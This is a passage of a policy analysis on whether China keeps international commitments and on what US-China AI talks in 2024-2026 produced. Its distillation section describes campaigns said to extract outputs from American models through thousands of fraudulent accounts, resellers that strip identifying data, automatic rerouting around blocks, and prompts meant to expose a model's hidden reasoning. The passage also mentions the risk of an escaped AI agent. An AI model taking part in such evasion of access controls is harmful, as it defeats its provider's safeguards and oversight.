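A later dispute was about pressure to hand over technology. The Office of the US Trade Representative concluded in March 2018 that Chinese officials used joint-venture requirements and licensing reviews to extract technology from foreign companies, and that China had promised at least eight times since 2010 not to do this. Beijing replied that the companies had signed voluntary business deals. The dispute is hard to settle because officials often applied the pressure orally, and companies that feared retaliation would speak only anonymously.

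China changed its laws again in March 2019. It repealed several licensing rules that the United States had challenged at the WTO, and it passed a foreign investment law that forbids officials to force technology transfers. Marco Rubio, then a senator and now secretary of state, dismissed the law as "a shiny object" that would not stop the theft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators skeptical of China's promise to stop taking US tech*. Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, also expected "a cat-and-mouse game", but he saw some value in the promise if breaking it would damage China's reputation.

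In *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO* (2018), James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute examined 22 completed complaints against China and found that it had moved toward greater market access in all but one. That is a decent record on written rules, though new problems keep appearing. For example, Chinese courts began ordering foreign patent owners not to sue in other countries, and in July 2025 WTO arbitrators found that this policy broke the WTO's intellectual property agreement. The record is also a poor guide to what officials ask for in private, because a WTO panel has no text of those conversations to compare with a treaty.

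### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On September 25, 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets and other intellectual property to benefit its companies. The promise was not legally binding, included no procedure for checking compliance, and did not cover ordinary espionage. Three months earlier, Washington had disclosed that hackers officials linked to China had taken the records of more than 20 million people from the agency that keeps federal personnel files. Another theft like that would not have broken the promise, because governments steal such files to identify and recruit spies rather than to help companies.

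The best-known evidence that China complied is *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 study by the American security company FireEye. It covered 72 hacking groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye saw more than 60 compromised networks a month in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by May 2016.

But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise cannot explain all of it. FireEye also credited American pressure and Xi's reorganization of the military, which brought scattered hacking units under central control. The Justice Department had indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014, and the Obama administration was preparing sanctions in the summer of 2015. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so the count would also have fallen if hackers had learned to hide better. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported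 attempts to break into seven American technology and drug companies within weeks of the promise, the earliest a day after it.

By 2018 American officials had concluded that China was breaking its word. The US Trade Representative reported in November that Chinese hacking for commercial gain had continued and become more frequent. In December the Justice Department indicted two men whom it accused of working with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. According to the indictment, their group broke into companies that manage other companies' networks, used that access to reach those companies' clients, and continued until 2018. Britain and other allies also blamed China. China said the United States had fabricated the accusations, and no court has tested them because the two men never came to trial.

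Not every 2018 indictment is evidence that China broke Xi's promise. In October 2018 the Justice Department charged ten people, including two intelligence officers, over a scheme to steal jet engine technology, but the hacking it described ended in May 2015, before Xi made the promise.

China probably cut back for a year or two, partly for its own reasons, and then resumed through intelligence agencies that were harder to catch. Opponents of negotiating are right to count this as a broken promise. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recalls the optimism of 2015 but now thinks the Communist Party treats hacking as one of many tools for getting American technology. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) also notes that it was never clear whether the promise covered later intrusions such as Volt Typhoon, a campaign against critical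 infrastructure. The same doubt applies to newer cases. In August 2026 the NSA (2026), America's signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI in warning about a China-linked group that targets military and infrastructure networks. The group threatens the United States, but Xi's promise was about theft for commercial advantage.

### The Phase One trade deal

People mostly remember the "Phase One" deal of January 2020 for China's failure to keep its promise to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated in 2022 that China had bought less than 60% of the total it promised, and so none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX caused some of the shortfall, and Bown thought the targets were unrealistic from the start.

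The deal's intellectual property chapter fared better. China promised heavier penalties for stealing trade secrets, a way to resolve patent disputes before a generic drug goes on sale, and longer patents to make up for regulatory delays. Within a year of signing, it had amended its patent, copyright and criminal laws and raised the maximum prison sentence for stealing trade secrets from seven years to ten. The US Trade Representative acknowledged these changes but kept China on its list of the worst offenders, saying the reforms depended on enforcement and did not go far enough. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into whether China had complied with the deal.

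China's interests explain much of the difference between the two halves. Mark Cohen of the Asia Society told the April hearing that China was becoming an innovator, for example in pharmaceuticals, and had revised its patent examination guidelines about 18 times, IPWatchdog reported. With inventions to protect, China had its own reasons to want stronger patents, but it had no such reason to buy more American goods than its companies wanted.

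### Missile and nuclear exports

In the early 1990s China told the United States that it would observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries to restrict exports of missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram warhead at least 300 kilometers. American intelligence then concluded that China had supplied Pakistan with M-11 missile technology, and the United States imposed sanctions in 1993. China denied breaking its word, and the dispute was partly about what the promise covered. China put the M-11's range at just under 300 kilometers, while the United States argued that it could fly farther with a lighter warhead. In 1994 China accepted the American interpretation, and the United States lifted the sanctions.

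In November 2000, China promised not to help any country build ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Ten months later, the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for supplying Pakistan's missile program. China published export rules in 2002, but the United States was still penalizing Chinese suppliers of Pakistan's program in 2024. In these later cases, it is often unclear whether the Chinese government approved the sales or did not stop them.

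China has a better record on nuclear exports. After Washington learned that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan about 5,000 magnets for enriching uranium, Beijing promised in May 1996 to stop helping nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors. The next year it promised to start no new nuclear projects with Iran, and it dropped a plan to build a uranium conversion plant there (Iran later built one using Chinese designs). In return, the Clinton administration opened the way for sales of American reactor technology. *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), Evan Medeiros's history of China's export policies, found that China's behavior changed more on nuclear exports than on missiles. China also declared a moratorium on nuclear tests in July 1996. The United States has accused it of a secret test in 2020, which Beijing denies.

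### Distillation

In 2026 the argument over China's conduct moved to distillation. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, had already told senators that Chinese laboratories were "extracting intellectual property and trade secrets" through distillation, as part of a case for tighter chip controls (Chhabra (2025), *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

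When the White House took up the accusation in April, Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, said that distillation can also remove safety guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In May, Senator Tillis said that China had "been caught red handed", MeriTalk reported.

The most detailed public accusation came on September 8, in an advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It named six companies and listed the American models that each had targeted. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the companies allegedly sent requests through resellers that removed identifying data, and that operators switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. Some prompts asked a model to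 explain how it had reached an earlier answer, which can expose reasoning the provider meant to hide. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build AI.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the logs belong to American companies that compete with the accused. The best independent evidence comes from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents for a report that The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a similar way. These projects are tiny compared with 16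 million exchanges and don't prove that anyone used fake accounts, but they leave little doubt that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models.

It is less clear how much distillation helps Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

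China's Commerce Ministry replied to the advisory the next day. It called distillation "a neutral technical method" that companies use everywhere, and said that American developers distill Chinese models too, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*. The ministry also called the geographical restrictions in American companies' user agreements unfair, and accused Washington of using security agencies to protect private business interests. Kendra Schaefer of the Trivium China Podcast reads this as a new argument that banning distillation is itself an unfair trade practice. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies, but in the same statement offered to discuss AI risks.

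Part of this reply is sound. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate and common method, and LawAI notes that Kratsios has called it a "vital part" of making open models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that American AI companies also face lawsuits from authors and artists who say the companies trained on their work illegally. But the ministry's defense of distillation doesn't cover the fraudulent accounts. A company that finds a contract unfair can refuse to sign it, but the unfairness doesn't justify opening thousands of accounts under false names.

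In April Lohn told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that it was uncertain whether U.S. laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit this kind of distillation. This distillation does break the companies' terms of service, which forbid using a model's outputs to build a competitor.

On the published evidence, distillation of American models does not break a promise by Beijing. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side said it was open to acting where distillation amounted to theft but made no concrete commitment. A critic could cite the 2015 promise, but would have to show that distillation counts as theft through hacking and that the government knowingly supported it. The September advisory alleged only that the distillation campaigns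 ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Chinese policy documents encourage distillation in general, but Reuters found none that told companies to distill American models.

The dispute is somewhat relevant to a future agreement because Beijing would have to police these same companies. Reuters also reported that Chinese developers had asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organized collection of their outputs, which suggests they do not intend to ignore the answer. So far, though, Beijing has had no reason to set strict limits, because its companies benefit from loose rules.

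### Chip smuggling

Smuggling advanced AI chips into China breaks American law, and Lohn puts the value of the smuggled chips in the billions of dollars. But Washington wrote the export controls to hold China back, and Beijing has never agreed to help enforce them. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil would need licenses for the most advanced chips. A Chinese spokesman called this "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). He also said it went against common understandings between the two countries, so each government now accuses the other of bad faith over chips.

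The smuggling isn't obviously Chinese policy either. Lohn points out that the chips get in despite restrictions by both governments, and that Beijing wants its companies to buy domestic chips even if this causes shortages. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on November 20 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders even for the H200, an Nvidia chip they can buy legally with a license (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). US enforcement has also been weak. The new licensing rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The smuggling is therefore poor evidence of whether China keeps its promises, but it does show how hard both governments find it to control traders who can make a fortune from one shipment.

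### CFC-11 and the Montreal Protocol

China joined the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, in 1991. It reported that its production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, ended in 2007. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions of the gas had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. They relied on measurements from remote stations and could trace the increase only as far as eastern Asia, not to a particular country.

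The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan, along with models of the wind, to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of extra emissions to eastern China, mostly to Shandong and Hebei. That was roughly half or more of the global increase, and nobody has fully explained the rest.

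Chinese officials said their inspectors had found too little illegal production to account for the scientists' figures, but they also stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants. Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported in 2021 that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen by 2019 to about their level before the rise. There is no good evidence that Beijing ordered or approved the violations. Some factories apparently used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the alternatives, and local officials failed to stop them.

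Several things helped in the CFC-11 case that an AI agreement might lack. The gas drifts across borders, so foreign scientists can measure it without China's permission. Training an AI model leaves no such trace, so verification would have to work differently. Good substitutes for CFC-11 existed, the treaty had a fund to help developing countries pay for them, and China gained no strategic advantage from cheap foam. Still, China's government responded to proof of a breach by fixing the problem.

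### How the American record looks from Beijing

China's Foreign Ministry, in turn, has repeatedly cited American withdrawals from agreements, including the Paris climate agreement and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. An open withdrawal is less harmful than secret cheating, because the other side finds out immediately and can respond. But when Trump left the Iran deal in 2018, international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, and a Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt whether the United States would keep a president's agreement after the next election.

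Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods after the 2018 inquiry into forced technology transfer, and in 2020 a WTO panel ruled that those tariffs broke the rules. The United States appealed to a body that could not hear the case because the United States had blocked the appointment of the body's judges. This does not excuse Chinese hacking, but it weakens the idea that China is unusual in putting its interests ahead of its commitments.

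### What past breaches predict

A government gains by breaking a promise if

*G* > *p* × *C* + *H*

where *G* is what it gains from the breach, *p* is the chance of getting caught, *C* is the cost of getting caught, and *H* is the harm the breach does to the government itself, even if nobody notices. The cases differ a great deal on these terms.

| Promise | What China gained by breaking it | Who could detect a breach | Result |
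|---|---|---|---|
| Change laws after losing at the WTO | Little | Anyone who reads the law | Mostly kept |
| No commercial hacking | Valuable designs at low cost | Security companies and intelligence agencies, often late | Broken after a lull |
| Phase One purchases | Avoided buying unwanted goods | Anyone with trade figures | Missed |
| No missile exports | Money and a stronger Pakistan | Mainly American intelligence | Broken repeatedly |
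| No CFC-11 | Slightly cheaper foam | Foreign scientists | Broken by factories, then largely repaired |

A promise not to steal intellectual property is close to the hardest kind to keep. *G* is large and *H* is close to zero, because a stolen design is just as useful to the thief whether or not everyone else respects the rule. China could sincerely think that a ban on commercial hacking was good for the world and still gain from being the one country that ignored it. Only the risk of punishment deters a government in that position. The Phase One purchases show that detection isn't enough, since China missed its targets even though everyone could see the shortfall.

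A rule to prevent accidents that would harm both countries can be different. If a Chinese laboratory loses control of an AI agent, the agent may well damage Chinese networks first. *H* is then large, and China may benefit from keeping the rule even if nobody monitors its compliance.

A broken promise is weaker evidence that a government cheats habitually if breaking it was profitable. As an illustration, suppose a habitual cheat breaks 95% of the promises that are profitable to break and 80% of the others, while an opportunist breaks 85% of the profitable ones but only 20% of the others. Someone who starts out thinking the two kinds of government equally likely, and then sees three profitable breaches, should put the chance of a habitual cheat at only 58%, because an opportunist would probably have done the same. If the government then keeps one promise that it had no reason to break, the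 chance drops to 26%.

China's record looks more like that of an opportunist. It improved its patent laws when it had patents to protect and cut back nuclear exports when it had something to gain, but it resumed hacking when that was to its advantage. This supports the case against negotiating limits that reduce a country's capability, such as a cap on training runs or a pause in frontier development. An opportunist breaks 85% of profitable promises, so for these limits it hardly matters which kind of government China has. Secretly exceeding a cap could be worth far more than a jet engine design. The record is good evidence that Beijing would be tempted, and that such an agreement would need a high chance of detection and a serious penalty.

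The same record is weak evidence about whether China will keep rules it would gain little by breaking. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions that use AI, and Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reported. If he is right, Chinese hacking is a poor guide to whether Beijing will comply. If a military later finds that it can strike faster without human involvement, its government will have a reason to break the promise, and the old cases will become relevant again.

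A promise to warn of an AI incident is more like the duty to report a disease outbreak than a commitment not to steal trade secrets. International health rules require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. China did well in 2013, when it reported a new strain of bird flu, H7N9, and quickly shared the virus's genetic sequence, but it did badly with COVID-19. The WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak on December 31, 2019, from a notice on a city website, asked Beijing for details the next day and received a reply on January 3. An Associated Press investigation later found that the government had held back the virus's genome for more than a week after state laboratories decoded it.

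Silence about COVID-19 hurt China as a whole, but it protected officials who expected blame. An escaped AI agent would give people a similar reason to stay silent, starting with employees of the company that lost it, so even a Chinese government that wanted to send a warning might not learn of the accident in time.

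## What the official AI talks of 2024 and 2026 produced

Opponents of negotiating also object to the talks themselves, arguing that Beijing uses them to gather information about the United States or to win relief from export controls. American and Chinese officials have now discussed AI several times, but the record of those meetings offers only limited evidence for checking this claim. Each government usually publishes only a short summary of a meeting (a readout), and a supposed agreement sometimes appears in only one side's account.

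### Geneva, May 2024

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to AI talks at their summit in Woodside, California. Tarun Chhabra, then a senior technology official at the National Security Council and later Anthropic's head of national security, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Their Chinese counterpart was Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. China's main economic planning agency and science ministry also sent officials.

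Washington wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and had said in advance that it would not negotiate over its technology controls. But four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

The Chinese account is friendlier in tone but confirms part of this. According to *Радио Китай*, a Bulgarian news item from 24 Chasa, Chinese state radio described a constructive exchange about technological risks and global governance, but also reported that Beijing had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. The White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. How much of the meeting the Chinese complaint took up remains in dispute, and the only detailed accounts come from the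 two governments and people who worked for them.

Chris McGuire, who worked at the National Security Council, says that American experts met diplomats who complained about export controls. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, makes the claim about information-gathering. As former officials, both could draw on colleagues and papers unavailable to outsiders, but they may also prefer to blame the other side when talks go nowhere. The delegation list partly supports their accounts. A diplomat responsible for relations with America led the Chinese side, but some of the delegates came from outside the foreign ministry.

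McGuire's claim and Hart's partly conflict. The four attendees describe much the behavior you would expect from a delegation that came to complain about chips, whereas one that came mainly to gather information would have spent its time asking questions. Hart could reply that a diplomat who complains also learns something from the response. The public record contains no example of China learning anything sensitive in Geneva, though a government that knew of one would probably keep it secret.

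The talks also gave the Americans information about Chinese views. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, concluded that Chinese officials found the loss of control over AI "a bit abstract" and tended to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing is as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claims. Their disagreement, though both drew on the same talks, suggests that officials can't learn very much about Chinese thinking from one meeting.

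No second round followed. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that the team's view was "far more laissez-faire" and it did not seem interested. That explains the lack of a second round in 2025, but not in the last eight months of Biden's term, although the poor start and the approaching election can't have helped.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

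Biden and Xi agreed on one specific point about AI before Biden left office. In Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments' readouts included this commitment and added that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The statement has no legal force. Biden and Xi did not sign a treaty, define "human control" or set up any way to check compliance. The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which makes it narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of an accord to keep AI out of their command and control. Either military could still let an AI system interpret radar data or recommend targets. If such a system gave a false warning and a president had only a few minutes to respond, the commitment would still be met because a human would make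 the decision.

Washington gave up nothing to get the 2024 statement. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments, and on May 2, 2024, less than two weeks before the Geneva talks, the State Department official Paul Dean publicly urged China and Russia to match them. Beijing probably gave up little as well, so the statement is limited evidence that China would accept harder terms. Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal", but little further cooperation followed before May 2026, as Agence France-Presse noted in The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

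### Beijing, May 2026

The Trump administration changed its mind about AI talks with China because of Anthropic's Mythos model. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May, American and Chinese officials quietly explored an emergency channel for AI. A senior American official told reporters that Washington wanted "a channel of communication" but had not decided what form it would take or how formal it would be.

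On May 14, during the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep nonstate actors from exploiting the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) also reports that Bessent planned to write "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and "then roll those out to the world".

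China's account was much shorter. On May 19, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention a protocol, nonstate actors or American values in the remarks the article carried.

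Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, was also on the trip, and his account was closer to Guo's than to Bessent's. At the end of May he said that the two sides had agreed to keep discussing whether to set guardrails together, Mitchell (2026) reports in *Hegseth*. So Bessent's protocol was at most a topic for those talks.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Those talks began on September 20, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng for several hours at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. Most of the agenda was trade. On AI, Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification mechanism for incidents that affect national security, according to UDN's *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制*. He also said greater transparency between the two leading AI powers was very important. China's state news agency called the trade discussions candid and constructive but gave few details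 about AI, according to Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026).

China's Commerce Ministry later called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, but technology and foreign policy officials ran those talks, whereas Bessent and He are in charge of economic relations.

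US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said after the meeting that export controls, which had dominated the Geneva talks, did not come up in the AI discussion. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were still one of Xi's top requests that week. But if Greer's account is right, the Chinese side was willing to keep the complaint out of the AI talks, as MacCarthy and Schonander had hoped. The arrangement is fragile because the two men who lead the AI dialogue also negotiate tariffs, and either could easily link the two subjects.

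Xi arrived in Washington on September 23. The next morning Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China felt the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Justice Department]!" China's readout of that day's talks doesn't support his claim about China. Xi told him that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of the technology (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

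Two days later the governments published the results, and this time their accounts nearly matched. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and said that the two countries had agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists the same dialogue and channel, with the next round in November. An incident channel is therefore one of the few things that both governments have announced in almost the same terms. CBS News reported that both also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, which is not specific to AI.

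The American and Chinese accounts differed mainly over a name. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence". The disagreement is harmless, but it shows how American officials can report a polite reply from Beijing as an agreement.

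A difference over purpose may matter more. Washington had agreed to a dialogue between two governments, but Beijing was describing it as a step toward rules for everyone. Two days before meeting Xi, Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On September 28, Guo said that Beijing wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI and called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further in October, saying that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

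McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In panel remarks reported in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Although he was very critical of the Geneva talks, he still saw some use in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a modest step that makes each side easier to predict.

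### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 10, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue so far, at a National Committee on US-China Relations dinner in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

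At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called joint efforts to improve AI governance indispensable. *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制* (2026), a short etnet report, does not mention any response from him to Bessent's list, so the exchange of testing practices remains an American expectation.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese readout, partly reproduced by Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The foreign ministry also said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it did not describe any agreed safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes.

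The claim that the United States and China agreed on military AI comes from Bessent, who described the agreement in more than one way in a CNBC interview on November 20, after returning from China. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He later said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne.

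These are very different commitments. The second version permits a drone to choose its own targets hours after a commander approves an operation, because a human launched the operation, while the first seems to forbid this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises much the same question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only approve the operation as a whole.

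VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi's statement about human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but Xi has used almost the same words about AI in general since September. The 2026 understanding covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement but has much less evidence behind it, because both governments published the 2024 commitment, whereas one cabinet secretary described the 2026 understanding on television.

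American and Chinese officers were meeting in Shanghai that same week, from November 18 to 20. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026) lists maritime and air safety as their subjects and does not mention AI. The presidents reached their agreement halfway through the officers' meeting, so the officers had little chance to act on it, and the omission is weak evidence that the militaries are ignoring it. Still, nobody has yet shown that the officers responsible for carrying out the agreement have discussed it.

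Some reports also credit the Shenzhen meeting with an agreement on "minimum guardrails", including BigGo Finance (2026), whose headline was "US, China Leaders Agree on 'Minimum Guardrails' for AI". The phrase seems to come from Trump's NBC interview on the day of the meeting. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which drew on Reuters, Trump said that he and Xi thought it was good to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what that meant, he said that they had not gone into definitions. Without the original interview or Chinese confirmation, the phrase is best treated as unconfirmed. Even if the quotation is accurate, the two presidents liked an idea without discussing what it involved. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced the next day were no more specific.

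He had told the other APEC leaders, by contrast, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, which he called "almost completely good" while conceding "some bad elements". The two positions could be reconciled, since a president may reject rules written by international bodies and still make a private arrangement with his main rival. But "anything to control or stifle" is broad enough to cover a limit he negotiated himself, and a Chinese official who heard both remarks could not be sure which one described American policy.

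### After Shenzhen

No confirmation has emerged that the November round of the dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a session for November 27. The two teams had been working out the agenda, participants and topics within the trade consultations, partly online. The governments have some room to claim that they kept their word either way, because the White House promised only an "exchange" by November, which The Korea Times took to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi. But an hour-long meeting in which the presidents also had to discuss tariffs, Taiwan and Iran would be a poor substitute for a full day of talks among people who test models.

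There is also no public sign that the incident channel works. Both governments said in September that they had agreed to establish it, and Bessent described it the same way in November, although etnet reported his speech as if the channel already existed. Neither government appears to have said which office would send or receive warnings, or which incidents would require one. Paul Triolo, the industry analyst, told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, and that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. Until this work is done, an American official who learned of an escaped AI agent would have to contact Beijing through channels that existed before the agreement.

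Other parts of the relationship have moved somewhat faster. Trump and Xi set up the Board of Trade in May to manage tariff cuts, and it first met on November 13, by video, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Even that took six months, and the tariff cuts are not final, so the AI channel's slow start may be due as much to ordinary bureaucracy as to bad faith.

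Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce remain to be discussed there, according to the Reuters report on AsiaOne. Ng notes that the truce runs until January 10, 2027. Trump could also use the meeting to put his joint guardrails in writing, but neither government has published a plan to do so.

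### What Beijing gained from the talks

Beijing has tried to turn AI talks into talks about export controls, since its own account of Geneva confirms that it raised them there, but it has gained little. The Biden administration tightened chip controls in December 2024, less than seven months after Geneva. The Commerce Department announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

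In May 2026, while Bessent was describing AI guardrails in Beijing, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. A critic could fairly ask whether the approvals were a reward for talking. Bessent told CNBC that he had no knowledge of them and that the Commerce Department made such decisions. The administration also had commercial reasons to allow the sales, and nobody has produced evidence that it approved them in exchange for the AI dialogue. But outsiders can't easily rule out such an exchange when one summit covers both subjects.

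The Los Angeles Times describes a subtler way for Beijing to gain, by saying that China is behind and then securing easier terms. Washington now believes this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization and when the Obama administration negotiated over hacking. Nothing like this has happened in the AI talks so far, mainly because they have not reached the stage of setting terms. China has no obvious easier terms to seek in a dialogue or a duty to send warnings. If the talks turned to a limit on frontier models, China could ask for a looser limit, and Remler's advice to enter the talks with "clear-eyed expectations" would matter much more.

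Hart's warning about information may also become more relevant. In Geneva the two sides mostly described their general approaches to AI risk. If they now exchange methods for testing models before release, as Bessent expects, American experts will reveal something about which dangerous abilities they look for and how well they can detect them. The Americans would get little in return if Beijing again sent mostly diplomats.

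### What is in force

The table shows the status of each arrangement in late November 2026. None of them has legal force, so "in force" means that the commitment stands or that the body has met.

| Subject | Who has announced it | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Both governments | In force as a political statement | Definitions and any means of checking |
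| AI dialogue | Both governments | In force; one session in September | Confirmation of the November round |
| Incident channel | Both governments | Agreed, with no sign that it works yet | Named offices, staff and a threshold for warnings |
| Faster work on military crisis communications | Both governments | Agreed | Any specific provision for AI |
| Protocol to keep powerful models from nonstate actors | Bessent; China speaks only of preventing misuse | Only announced | A text |
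| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent | Only announced | Chinese confirmation and a list of participants |
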